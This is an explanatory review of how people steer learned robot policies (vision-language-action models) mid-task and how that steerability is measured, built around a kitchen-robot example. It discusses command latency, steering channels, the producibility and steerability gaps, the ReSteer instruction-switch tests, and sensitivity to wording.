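# Measuring whether people can reliably steer learned robot policies

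## How learned robot policies work and how people steer them

A learned robot policy is a model trained on recorded data that converts a robot's sensor readings, and usually an instruction, into movements. Steering a policy means changing what it does while it runs, without retraining it, through words, pointing, drawing or manual input. A policy can perform well on its own and still be hard for a person to redirect halfway through a task, so autonomous performance and steerability need to be measured separately.

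We use one example throughout. Someone tells a robot arm in a kitchen to put a bowl on a shelf. When the arm has carried the bowl halfway there, the person notices that the bowl is dirty and tells the robot to put it in the sink instead.

### From demonstrations to movements

Most current policies learn from demonstrations. A person drives the robot through a task by remote control while software records the camera images, joint positions and motor commands. Training then adjusts the model until it assigns a high probability to the person's movements, given the recorded images and the instruction. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. The recordings can be short if a general policy already exists. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted one to table tennis with about 14 minutes of recordings.

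A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy made by adapting a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text, to output robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a model of about 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. Its inputs are a text prompt, the robot's joint positions, and images from up to four cameras with a few seconds of history. It outputs target positions for the joints or the gripper. Other VLAs output seven numbers per time step: three for moving the gripper through space, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it.

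This training recipe does not guarantee that the model will follow instructions. Ai and colleagues note that if the robot in the recordings always does the same thing in a given scene, the trained model will often ignore language there and copy the familiar behaviour. For example, if every recording of an arm holding a bowl in this kitchen ends at the shelf, the images alone predict the next movement, and training does not push the model to respond differently to "sink" and "shelf".

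### Why a new command takes effect late

A VLA usually computes an action chunk, a short run of future movements, and the robot executes some or all of it before the policy computes again. Chunks make motion more coherent and help compensate for the slowness of large models. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA that needed 321 milliseconds per computation even after other researchers had optimised it for speed. A robot running at 50 steps a second needs a new command every 20 milliseconds.

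However, the policy computes each chunk from the images and words available when the computation begins, so a command that arrives a moment later cannot change that chunk. Lu and colleagues worked out the resulting delay for sudden events in the scene, and the same reasoning should hold for new instructions, since the policy also reads them only when a computation starts. Let L be the time one computation takes and E the time the robot spends executing its part of a chunk. If the robot keeps moving while the policy prepares the next chunk, computations start every E seconds. A command that comes just before a start waits L, while one that comes just after waits E for the next computation to start and L for it to finish, or E + L in total. For commands at random moments, the average wait is L + E/2. If the robot stands still during each computation, the average rises to 1.5L + E/2 and the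 worst case to 2L + E.

For π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, Lu and colleagues put the average delay at 130 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card and 470 on a cheaper one. Both figures assume that the robot keeps moving and executes the shortest stretch that the hardware allows. Many systems execute longer stretches. π0.7 runs 15 or 25 steps of each 50-step chunk, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at 50 steps a second, and its training allows for computation delays of up to 240 milliseconds. With the longer stretch and the maximum computation delay, a new instruction could take 0.74 seconds to take effect. In that time, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would carry the bowl another 18 centimetres towards the shelf.

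Executing shorter stretches also causes problems. Successive chunks can follow different plans, such as one that passes over an obstacle and one that passes under it, and frequent switching between them makes the arm jerk. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, found another problem on a conveyor-belt task. One version of their policy barely moved during the first steps of each chunk, so when they made it recompute early, it kept repeating the slow start and never got past it. That version worked best when it executed 15 steps at a time, while a less trained version of the same policy worked best with 5.

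Black and colleagues reduce the jerks by keeping the movements the robot is already committed to and pulling later ones towards the old plan, less and less strongly. So the first movements after the instruction "put it in the sink" presumably still look somewhat like going to the shelf.

### Steering channels, from coarse to fine

The inputs that a person can give range from a sentence naming the goal to a joystick that dictates every movement.

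| Channel | What the person supplies in the bowl example | What the policy still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Task sentence | "Put the bowl in the sink" | The order of steps, the route, the speed, where and how to let go |
| Subtask | "Move the bowl over the sink", then "lower it" | How to carry out each step |
| Motion phrase | "Move left" | How far, how fast and, often, towards what |
| Point or path on the camera image | A click on the sink, or a line leading to it | Depth, wrist angle, speed and, after a click, the route |
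| Keyboard or joystick nudge | A direction, for as long as the person presses | The fine motion during the nudge, and everything after it |
| Full takeover | Every movement of the arm | Nothing, until the person lets go |

How well a policy follows commands given in words depends on its training data. Robot datasets usually label each recording with one short task sentence, so policies get little practice with other kinds of commands. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used other AI models to relabel a dataset, turning about 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands that also cover subtasks, motions, gripper paths and points. The paper's policy receives points and paths as text too, written as pixel coordinates. Coordinates help when the policy does not know the word for an object or when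 the scene contains two objects with the same name.

Learned policies don't always follow motion phrases literally. When told to "move left", the arm in Chen and colleagues' tests headed towards an object on the left instead of just moving left, because the policy stays close to the kinds of movement in its training data. If a dish rack is on the same side as the sink, a robot told to "move left" may well take the bowl to the rack.

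Entering such commands also takes time. In Chen and colleagues' interface, the operator interrupts the robot, types a command and, if the command refers to a place, clicks on the image before the robot resumes. They made the operator wait at least two seconds between commands, partly to stop people from driving the arm by constantly rewording the instruction. With π0.7, a person can talk the robot through a task one subtask at a time, and each new computation uses the latest subtask.

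Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, argue that language is poorly suited to fine corrections in real time, while driving the arm by hand discards the policy's learned skill. Their compromise is a keyboard with six directions. The policy they use generates each chunk of motion as a sequence of tokens, from the broad shape of the movement to the detail. A key press fixes a few tokens near the start, and the policy generates the rest to fit them, the camera images and the instruction. When operators used the keys to push a drawer shut, the policy's share of the motion slowed the arm and the drawer closed gently. Chan and Kao think the drawer would have slammed if the keys had controlled the motors directly.

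A joystick nudge can also act after the policy has finished computing. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, mix the two sources of movement at every time step:

executed motion = α × policy's motion + (1 − α) × person's motion

When the stick is at rest, α is 1 and the policy alone controls the arm. When the person moves the stick, the simplest scheme sets α to 0.5, an equal blend, and full takeover sets it to 0. A third scheme computes α from the angle θ between the person's motion and the policy's, as 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)). This gives almost 1 when the motions point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and almost 0 when they are opposed. Suppose the policy pushes the bowl right, towards the shelf, and the person pushes equally hard to the left. The arm stalls under the equal blend because the two motions cancel, but the bowl moves left under the other two schemes.

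Joystick nudges can take effect before a chunk ends. On the real arm, Zhou and colleagues' system read the joystick 15 times a second, while the policy recomputed only twice a second. But a nudge doesn't change the instruction. If the person steers the bowl over the sink and releases the joystick, the policy takes over again with "put the bowl on the shelf" still in its prompt, and may well carry the bowl back. Nudges are therefore suited to a robot that has the right goal but is pursuing it badly. To change the goal, the person needs to either change the instruction too or keep control of the joystick until the bowl is down.

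### What has to go right

For the bowl to end up in the sink, five things have to happen in order.

1. The person notices that the robot is doing something she does not want. Here she has changed her mind, so this is easy. If the robot had misread the first instruction, she would have to infer that from the way the arm moves, perhaps over a webcam, as the recruited participants in Zhou and colleagues' study did.
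2. She chooses an input. That takes a guess about what this policy responds to, and a newcomer has no particular reason to expect that "move left" means "go to something on the left".
3. The system receives the input. The microphone has to catch "sink", or the click has to land on it, and a command in words then waits for the next computation.
4. The policy changes course, meaning that the next chunk heads for the sink. Automated tests have found policies that carry on with the old instruction at this point.
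5. The robot finishes the new task. It has to lower the bowl into the sink from a position halfway to a shelf, and the demonstrations may contain few movements that begin there.

In a test without a person, a script swaps the instruction at a chosen moment. Such a test measures only whether the policy changes course and whether it finishes. It omits the first two steps and most of the third, where a person might look away or choose a poor phrase, or the instruction might be misheard. If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the bowl would reach the sink in 59% of attempts, but a test of the last two steps alone would show an 81% success rate.

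A scripted test can also underestimate what people could get out of the policy. A person who sees "put it in the sink" fail can point at the sink or grab the joystick, but a script that sends one command does neither. The steerability gap is the difference between the best the policy could do for a goal and what people get from it by steering.

### Trials and conditions

Researchers measure performance by running trials, which roboticists also call rollouts. A trial is one attempt at a task, from a set starting scene to success, failure or timeout. The success rate is the percentage of trials in which the robot completes the whole task before time runs out or an unrecoverable failure occurs.

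Success rates depend on when a trial ends and whether partial completion earns credit. On the real arm, Zhou and colleagues allowed 50 seconds and stopped the trial as soon as an object fell over, so operators could not recover from that mistake. In a simulated kitchen, an expert operator driving the arm by hand completed 47% of subtasks with a limit of 12 seconds each and 87% with a limit of 36 seconds. Chan and Kao had a robot swap two sponges in three moves and counted each move as a third of a success, so the policy on its own scored 16.7% without ever completing the swap.

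Studies of steering compare up to three conditions. Under full autonomy, the policy runs with no human input after the first instruction. Under teleoperation, a person controls every movement. Shared autonomy combines human input with the policy's own actions, and includes takeover schemes in which control passes back and forth. If shared autonomy outperforms full autonomy, the person is contributing something. Showing that the policy also contributes requires a comparison with teleoperation, because an operator with a takeover button could do the whole job by hand.

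Full autonomy is an unfair baseline when a person redirects the robot from putting the bowl on the shelf to putting it in the sink. A policy that receives only the first instruction, "put the bowl on the shelf", will fail the new task every time, however capable it is, so any steering that works at all will look good by comparison. A fairer baseline is a trial in which the robot is given the instruction "put the bowl in the sink" from the start.

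## What it means to say that people can steer a policy

When someone tells a robot at the start to "put the bowl in the sink", the result gives some idea of what its policy can do. Someone who redirects the robot to the sink when it is already halfway to the shelf may get a worse result. To measure how well people can steer, we have to separate what the policy cannot do at all from what it can do but people fail to get it to do. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to separate the two for models that generate images and text.

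### Two gaps

Vafa and colleagues start with one person who has one goal, and with a function r that scores every possible result by how well it serves that goal. The person's shortfall is the best conceivable score minus the score of what she ends up with. It has two parts:

r\*(X) − r(h(m, r)) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h(m, r))]

- X is the set of all conceivable results, whether or not this model can give them.
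- m is the model, and S is the set of results that it can give under some input.
- r\*(X) and r\*(S) are the highest scores to be found in those two sets.
- h(m, r) is the result that a person with goal r ends up with after using model m.

The first bracket is the producibility gap, the loss that no input could have avoided, and the second is the steerability gap, the loss that arises in steering. The equation always holds because r\*(S) cancels out. Neither bracket can be negative, because X contains everything in S, and S contains the result the person got.

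Suppose the kitchen robot ignores "put it in the sink" and keeps carrying the bowl to the shelf, but would take it to the sink if someone clicked on the sink in the camera image. If a person tries only the sentence, her failure counts towards the steerability gap, even though most people would blame the robot. If no phrase, click or nudge gets the bowl into the sink, the failure counts towards the producibility gap.

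### Asking people to reproduce a result

The steerability gap is hard to measure directly. A researcher would need to know the person's goal precisely enough to score results against it, and also to find the best result in S, which could mean searching through everything the model can do.

The goal-reproduction task avoids both problems. Vafa and colleagues draw a result, x_g, from the model itself, show it to a person and ask her to make the model produce it again. Her score for any result x is then minus its distance from the goal:

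r(x) = −d(x_g, x)

Here d is the distance as other people judge it, which is never negative and is zero between a thing and itself. The model has just produced x_g, so x_g is in S, and the best score available in S is −d(x_g, x_g) = 0. Putting this into the second bracket gives

steerability gap = 0 − (−d(x_g, h(m, r))) = d(x_g, h(m, r))

The gap is the distance between what the person saw and what she got, and a separate group of people can rate it by eye. The producibility gap is zero here because the model can produce the ideal result.

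Vafa and colleagues ran this task with ten text-to-image models and 277 participants recruited online. They made 554 goal images by feeding the models random captions. Participants saw a goal image without its caption and had five attempts to write a prompt that would reproduce it. They saw the generated image after each attempt. Other people then rated 60% of the results unsatisfactory and were "very satisfied" with 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no improvement. This figure ranged from 51% for the worst model to 74% for the best.

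Poor descriptions explain only part of this. In 54% of cases, raters thought the participant's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it. In a smaller study with five language models, 62 people tried to get a model to rewrite a headline in a particular way, and the results were about as poor. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than a fifth of the headlines, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time.

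### How much of the improvement was steering

People's best attempts were 23% better than their first on an automatic measure of image similarity. But the best of five attempts will tend to be better than the first even if people have learned nothing about the model.

To see how much this mattered, Vafa and colleagues took 100 of the participants' first prompts and had the language model GPT-4o write four variations of each. GPT-4o saw neither the goal image nor the image that the first prompt had produced. The best of its four variations achieved 52% of the improvement that people had made with four rewrites. With 20 variations, the figure was 87%.

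So at most part of the improvement is evidence that people were learning to steer. They may still have learned something, since about half of the improvement remains unexplained. The control also involved more than chance, because GPT-4o was asked for "more detailed" variations, and adding detail may help with almost any prompt.

Robot studies could use a similar control. A gripper stuck on the edge of a drawer may come free after any nudge, so an operator who frees it hasn't necessarily steered it well. Replaying one operator's nudges in another operator's trial, or sending random nudges, would show how often an uninformed correction works just as well.

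The size of the gap also depends on the interface. In a second study, with 500 participants and a single image model, some people rewrote prompts while others chose between variations the system offered. The last image was better than the first 55% of the time with rewriting and 74% of the time with the better version of the choosing interface. A steerability gap is therefore a property of the policy and the interface together, and a robot that people steer badly by voice may be easy to steer by clicking.

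The task gives people a finished goal, so it cannot measure whether they know what they want. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that draws out people's preferences in a structured way. Users rated it 4.91 for clarifying their intentions, against 3.88 for the comparison system, which suggests that vague goals are part of the difficulty. Someone who changes her mind about a bowl halfway through a task has the same problem.

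### The same sum for a robot

In a made-up example, people want a robot to do 100 tasks, each scored as done or not done. The best steering anyone has found completes 80 of them, while recruited operators complete 50. Of the 50 tasks the operators don't complete, 20 belong to the producibility gap and 30 to the steerability gap.

However, the 80 comes from a search that was probably incomplete. Perhaps an expert operator tried a dozen phrasings and some clicks on each task. If someone later finds a phrasing that works for 8 more tasks, the ceiling rises to 88 while the operators' 50 stays the same, so the producibility gap falls to 12 and the steerability gap rises to 38. The 30 is therefore a lower bound on the steerability gap, and the 20 is an upper bound on the producibility gap. Vafa and colleagues had the same difficulty when they estimated how close an image model could come to pictures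 made by other models. There were far too many possible prompts to try them all, so they tried at most 30 combinations of prompt and random seed per picture and took the best.

The 30 is a lower bound only if two conditions hold. First, the 80 must not include lucky successes. If a phrase works half the time and the expert tries it four times, he has a 94% chance of seeing at least one success, and may count the task as one the robot can do. Rerunning the successful phrase in fresh trials fixes this. Second, both figures must refer to the same steering channels. If the expert may also take over by hand, the 80 no longer measures the policy.

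Goal reproduction carries over fairly naturally to robots. In the scene-recovery task in *Assistron* (2026), for example, people use a robot to rearrange objects until they match a given configuration. But for the distance between the result and the target configuration to measure steerability alone, the target should be one that the same policy has produced from the same starting scene.

### What a physical robot changes

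A robot can start from the same scene with the same instruction and end up somewhere different. This affects the derivation above. Suppose the sampled goal is a bowl that happened to land upside down in the sink. The policy did produce it, so it belongs to S, but no instruction will reliably produce it again. Even the best input then leaves some distance from the goal on average, and we have to subtract it:

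steerability gap = average distance people achieve − average distance under the best input

Researchers can estimate the second term by repeating whatever instruction produced the goal and measuring how much the results vary. If the original instruction isn't the best one, this subtracts too much, so the overall estimate is again a lower bound.

Chance also makes it less clear what "the policy can do it" means. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian et al., 2026) counts a task as feasible from a given state of the robot and its surroundings only if the policy succeeds from there with at least some chosen probability. *GENCTRL* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) also uses a threshold, for generative models, and calculates how many samples it takes to find every outcome above it. If an outcome has probability p, m independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. With N possible outcomes, the probability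 of missing at least one that has probability p or more is at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below 5% with ten outcomes and a threshold of 5% takes 104 trials. A chatbot can easily run that many, but a robot that takes a minute per trial needs nearly two hours for a single starting scene. The probabilities also depend on how the researchers sample the inputs, so an outcome that random commands almost never produce may still be easy to get for a person who knows what to say.

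A robot's errors can be permanent. In the image study, a participant could fail four times without affecting the fifth attempt, because each prompt started afresh. If each attempt succeeds half the time, five fresh attempts produce at least one success 97% of the time. If half of all failures prevent further attempts, because the bowl breaks or rolls out of reach, that figure drops to 67%. An operator who learns by trial and error will therefore succeed much more often in a test that resets the scene after each failure than in a kitchen.

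The policy also tends to be able to reach fewer results as the task proceeds. Chen, Tian and colleagues switched the instruction at different moments in simulated tasks and found that switching worked early on but much less well later. The three VLAs they tested each completed more than 90% of tasks when given one instruction from the start, but averaged only 25% to 40% after a switch. Cheng and colleagues make a related distinction between a result being reachable, which means the system can get to it from one particular starting point, and the system being controllable, which means it can get there from every starting point. An arm halfway to the shelf is at a new starting point, so success from the table is little evidence that the policy will succeed from there.

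So the ceiling depends on when the person first wanted the outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best steering gets the bowl into the sink in 95 of 100 trials when it begins at the start and in 70 when it begins halfway to the shelf, and that operators who step in at the halfway point succeed in 60. If the person changed her mind only at that point, the fair ceiling is 70 and the steerability gap is 10. If she had wanted the sink all along and noticed the robot's mistake late, the ceiling is 95 and the gap is 35, of which 25 come from the delay. The robot's movements may look identical in the two cases.

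### Four claims

"People can steer this policy" can mean any of the following:

1. The instruction changes the robot's actions.
2. The wanted result is reachable, meaning that some input produces it.
3. People do reach it.
4. Nearly everyone reaches it nearly every time.

Each claim implies the ones above it if we set luck aside and the policy would not have pursued the goal anyway, but no claim implies the ones below it. Definitions in robotics papers often don't make clear which claim is meant. *MolmoAct* (2025), which presents a VLA that follows paths drawn on the camera image, defines steerability as the ability to guide a policy to different behaviours with instructions from a user. A demonstration by the developers could satisfy this definition without showing much about whether anyone else can steer the policy.

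A high success rate doesn't even show that the instruction changes the robot's actions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model given no instructions in training or testing completed 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that did get instructions. The images were nearly enough to identify the task, as with the bowl that always goes to the shelf in training. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a meaningless string of letters, and the robot still made nearly the same movements and went for the salad dressing. A test of whether the instruction changes the actions therefore has to keep the scene fixed and change the instruction to another task that is possible there. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) does this and reports that policies often fail to follow the new instruction.

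It also matters which words change. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) altered the instructions given to two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both reacted strongly to changed direction words and to an empty instruction, but comparatively little to synonyms or to the names of objects that weren't in the scene. We would want a policy to ignore a change of synonym, but it is more worrying if it ignores that the requested object is missing. A strong reaction also proves little by itself, because a policy that moved erratically whenever it met an unfamiliar word would react strongly too.

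A policy can react to an instruction in a way that looks sensible and still not do what was asked. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, ran 381 trials of π0.5 in which they changed the instruction, the scene or both. In 69% of trials, the robot carried out a behaviour from its training: the original task, another task it had practised, or a mixture of the two. It followed or roughly followed the changed requirement in only 27%. When asked to put a plate on a cabinet, for instance, the robot might neatly put a bowl there. Changing the instruction sometimes changed what the robot did, but often it switched to another practised task instead of the requested one.

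Chen, Hou and colleagues also changed the policy's internal state directly. While the robot worked on one task, they replaced part of that state with the one computed from another task's opening scene and instruction. The arm then ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none without the swap, but it never completed the other task. This shows that an intervention can redirect an arm without getting the task done. However, the swap also cut the policy off from an up-to-date view of the scene, which may be why it never finished, so the result is only weak evidence of what ordinary instructions could achieve.

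People can reach the intended result without steering the policy if it does only one thing. For example, a policy might always put the bowl on the shelf, whatever anyone says. If researchers draw their goals from that policy's own results, every goal will be a bowl on the shelf, so every operator will succeed and the steerability gap will be zero. Vafa and colleagues point out this problem and demonstrate a milder form of it. When they restricted an image model to fewer random seeds, people came closer to their goal images, but the model became worse at matching images from other sources.

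The remedy is to report both gaps, and to choose the wanted tasks before looking at what the policy can do. On the list of 100 tasks above, the shelf-only policy would have a steerability gap of 0 and a producibility gap of 99. The choice of tasks also affects the gaps measured for less extreme policies. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) points out that people often ask language models for text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for text that is more formal and shorter, so a benchmark built from typical requests hardly tests the second combination. Similarly, goals sampled from a robot policy's own behaviour will favour what it already does often. They may hardly include requests to stop halfway and do something else, which are the requests a person most needs the policy to follow.

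A high average success rate doesn't show that nearly everyone can steer a policy. Suppose 20 operators each make 10 attempts to redirect the bowl, and 180 of the 200 attempts succeed. Every operator may have succeeded nine times out of ten. Or 18 may never have failed and 2 never succeeded, perhaps because of their accents or because they kept using a phrase that the policy misinterprets. The average is 90% either way. Vafa and colleagues' formula doesn't distinguish these cases because it treats h as an aggregate over people, though they note that h could differ from one person to the next. A claim of reliability needs two numbers, such as "95% of people succeed in at least 95% of attempts", and a statistical test that treats operators, not just attempts, as the sample.

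## Automated tests of steerability

The easiest way to test whether a policy can change course is to have a script switch its instruction while it runs. Nobody has to watch the robot, so researchers can repeat the test thousands of times. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues do this with LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that share one tabletop. The tasks include putting a bowl on the stove, opening a drawer and putting a wine bottle on a rack.

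### Switching the instruction

The test works as follows.

1. The robot starts on task A with A's standard instruction.
2. At a chosen moment, the script replaces this with the standard instruction for task B.
3. The policy carries on, and the simulator checks whether B gets done.
4. The script repeats this ten times, because the policy's output varies by chance.
5. It then goes through every other moment, every other task B and every other task A.

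The steerability score is the average success rate over all these trials. With n tasks, k moments and r repeats, the number of trials is

n × (n − 1) × k × r

Multiplying 10 tasks by 9 alternatives to each, 20 moments and 10 repeats gives 18,000 trials, the total in the paper's abstract. The paper doesn't state the 20 directly, but its settings list moments from step 0 to step 100 at intervals of 5. Including both ends would give 21 moments and 18,900 trials, so the script probably skipped one end. If it kept step 0, one trial in twenty runs task B from the start.

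OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, scored 25.2%, MolmoAct scored 29.5% and π0.5 scored 40.3%, while each scored over 90% on single tasks. If each policy went through all 18,000 trials, chance would change its score by less than one percentage point. The choice of tasks affects the score more. On three tasks in another LIBERO scene, the baseline policy completed 90.3% of single tasks but only 25.8% after a switch.

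### Steerable states

Chen, Tian and colleagues also define steerability state by state, where a state is the whole situation at one moment, including the positions of the arm and the objects. They choose a threshold α for the probability of success. Let S_A be the set of states from which the policy completes task A with probability α or more when it has A's instruction, and let S_B be the same for task B. A state in S_A is steerable from A to B if the policy, after a switch to B's instruction there, completes B with probability α or more. The steerability coverage ratio counts the states that are steerable in both directions:

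SCR = (states steerable both ways) / (states in S_A, S_B or both)

If the policy can complete at least one of the two tasks from 100 states, and switching works both ways in 30 of them, the ratio is 0.3.

The paper seems to overlook a consequence of these definitions. A policy that responds only to its current input has no memory of having worked on A, so giving it B's instruction in some state has the same effect whether it got there by doing A or started there. A state is therefore steerable from A to B exactly when it belongs to both S_A and S_B, and the ratio is the overlap of the two sets divided by their union. The paper says that policies often fail to switch in states from which both tasks are feasible, and that a switch from A to B can work where the reverse fails. Under the formulas as written, neither can happen in a single state unless the policy remembers something of A. The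 measured scores can still differ by direction, because runs of task A pass through different states from runs of task B.

Chen, Tian and colleagues attribute failures after a switch to poor steerability because the policy performs each task well by itself. But if the arm is holding the bowl when the script switches to the wine bottle task, the robot first has to put the bowl down, and the demonstrations of the bottle task presumably never begin with the arm holding a bowl. Some of these failures may therefore reflect the producibility gap, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor steerability.

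As a task proceeds, the policy may also rely more on the images and less on the instruction. Chen, Tian and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the robot's current task from the policy's internal encoding of the camera images, without the instruction. The classifier did poorly before the robot had grasped anything, but was almost always right afterward. So once the robot is holding an object, the images alone may be enough for the policy to continue the old task, even if the instruction changes. The classifier's accuracy shows that this information is available to the policy, but the policy may not use it.

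To fix this, they add examples of switching between tasks to the training data. They generate short movements from a state in task A to a similar state in a demonstration of task B, then train the policy on these movements and on its own successful switches. This raised the average score by 11 percentage points, which would put π0.5 at roughly 0.51. In the second scene, success after a switch rose from 25.8% to 44.1%.

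### A cheaper measure

On a real robot, 18,000 trials of a minute each would take 300 hours. Chen, Tian and colleagues therefore propose a proxy that needs no trials. In a given state, the policy computes what it would do under each instruction, without moving the robot, and the researchers measure how much the instruction matters. The quantity is the conditional mutual information between instruction and action:

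I(action; instruction | s) = H(action | s) − H(action | s, instruction)

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the action is. The first term is the uncertainty in state s when we don't know which instruction the policy received, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when we do know it.

Suppose the arm is holding the bowl and receives "sink" and "shelf" equally often. If it always goes left for the sink and right for the shelf, learning the instruction removes the one bit of uncertainty about its direction, so the information is one bit. If the arm always goes right, there is no uncertainty to remove, so the information is zero. It is also zero if the arm picks a direction at random regardless of the instruction.

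Chen, Tian and colleagues estimate this from 32 action chunks per instruction. For each state, ten instructions require 320 computations, whereas the full test requires 90 trials.

They argue that high information is necessary for steerability. For two equally likely instructions, the information is at least ½d², where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of actions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap). If a switch can only work in states where d is at least ε, every steerable state has information of at least ½ε², so the share of states that reach this level is an upper limit on the coverage ratio.

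However, the assumption about ε doesn't always hold. Before the arm has picked up the bowl, "sink" and "shelf" require the same movement, so the information should be close to zero, yet switching between the two instructions may work perfectly. Low information is a bad sign only in states where the two tasks require different movements.

High information isn't sufficient either, since it shows that the instruction changes the action but not that the new action is right. According to the paper's appendix, different instructions can push the policy towards different wrong movements, or one instruction can make it settle confidently on a wrong one. Chen, Hou and colleagues similarly found that π0.5 often responds to a changed instruction by carrying out some other task it was trained on.

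Across policies and stages of training, the proxy had a correlation of 0.74 with the steerability score, and among versions of π0.5 the correlation exceeded 0.9. A correlation of 0.74 means the proxy accounts for about 55% of the variation in scores, which is enough to rank policies roughly. Chen, Tian and colleagues also use the proxy to choose the moments within a task that most need extra training data, but the evidence for this use is weaker. On a real arm, training on 50 switches from low-information states led to 80% success, compared with 75% for 50 switches chosen at random, a difference that one extra success in twenty trials would produce.

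### Results on a real arm

The real-robot experiments used four tasks in a mock kitchen. According to the paper's text, π0.5 succeeded in 7% of switches as released, 33% after further training on demonstrations of the four tasks, and 73% after ReSteer training. The paper's table gives different figures.

| Switch | π0.5 as released | Trained on demonstrations | ReSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close oven → bowl on shelf, before grasping | 100% | 0% | 80% |
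| Bowl on shelf → close oven, before grasping | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Tea bag in drawer → bowl on shelf, before grasping | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Bowl on shelf → bowl in sink, while carrying | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Close oven → tea bag in drawer, while placing | 0% | 60% | 85% |
| Average of the rows | 24% | 40% | 93% |

The paper mentions three steering scenarios, but no three of these rows average to both 7% and 33%. In an earlier version of the paper, the last two ReSteer figures were 80% and 60%, and the text already gave 73%. The text may therefore be partly out of date, although the five earlier figures average 84%, not 73%. The last two cases had been the worst, so only they received an extra round of training, after which their figures rose. The ReSteer column therefore mixes two treatments.

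ReSteer succeeded 2.2 times as often as the policy trained on demonstrations according to the text, and 2.3 times as often according to the table. The absolute success rates are much less certain than this ratio. Most of the percentages are multiples of 20, so some rows may come from only five trials. A switch that works 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five.

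In the fourth row, our kitchen example, ordinary demonstrations already raised success from 20% to 80%. In the first row, the same training reduced it from 100% to 0%. Because the rates are so uneven, we can learn little about any one switch from the average over all five.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports any human participants. The abstract says that better steerability lets users give the robot any task at any time, but the experiments measure only how the policy responds to prepared instructions.

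### Changing the words

ReSteer uses one wording for each task, while other automated tests keep the task the same and vary the wording. The standard LIBERO test repeats the training instructions exactly and only shifts the objects slightly, so, as *LIBERO-PRO* points out, a score above 90% does not show how a policy handles other phrasings. When *LIBERO-PRO* rephrased the instructions, policies seemed fairly robust, but it attributes much of this to memorised movements. It also combined two instructions that worked separately, putting a bowl on the stove and turning the stove on, and the policy consistently failed the combination.

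When a policy does respond to wording, a single word can decide whether it succeeds. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) searched for phrasings that differ by one edit but lead to very different success rates. In simulation, π0.5 turned on a stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% of trials when told to "switch on the hot plate". "Fire up the stove" also worked every time, while "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. For π0, an older model from the same company, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 percentage points. General advice to users wouldn't solve this, because the same edit can help in one task and hurt in another. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success by 61 points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another.

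These extreme cases come from a deliberate search, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary user would run into such a problem. Watts and Cui also didn't correct for testing many pairs, and they expect about 21 of the 426 pairs for π0.5 to look significant by chance. A difference between 100% and 2% over 50 trials each is not due to chance, but some of the smaller differences may be.

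They also searched for the best phrasing of each task. A language model proposed 16 phrasings in each of three rounds, guided by the earlier scores, and the researchers retested the winner on object layouts that weren't used to choose it. For tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data, the best phrasing raised success only from 97% to 99%. For other tasks, it raised success from 52% to 66%, so at least 14 percentage points of their apparent inability were due to wording and count toward the steerability gap.

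Deliberately convoluted wording reduced success from 97% to 47% on tasks in the fine-tuning data, but made no measurable difference on other tasks. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy attends to language only where it was trained to.

The result also depends on how researchers reword the instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared two ways of testing sensitivity to language and found that they disagree, so a single figure for "language robustness" would depend largely on the choice of method. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) looks for the source of the problem inside the model. The researchers check which of ten original instructions, given in the same scene, leads to movements most like those the policy computes for a reworded instruction. They conclude that the language part of the model preserves the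 information about the task, but the part that produces movements mishandles it.

Real-robot tests have a further difficulty because there is no simulator to check whether the task got done. One option is to use a vision-language model as the judge. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested such judges on 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 rewordings of the goals, and found that rewording alone could change the verdict on identical behaviour from failure to success. A wording test that uses such a judge may therefore partly measure the judge's sensitivity to wording rather than the policy's. Models trained specifically to judge robot behaviour were much more stable.

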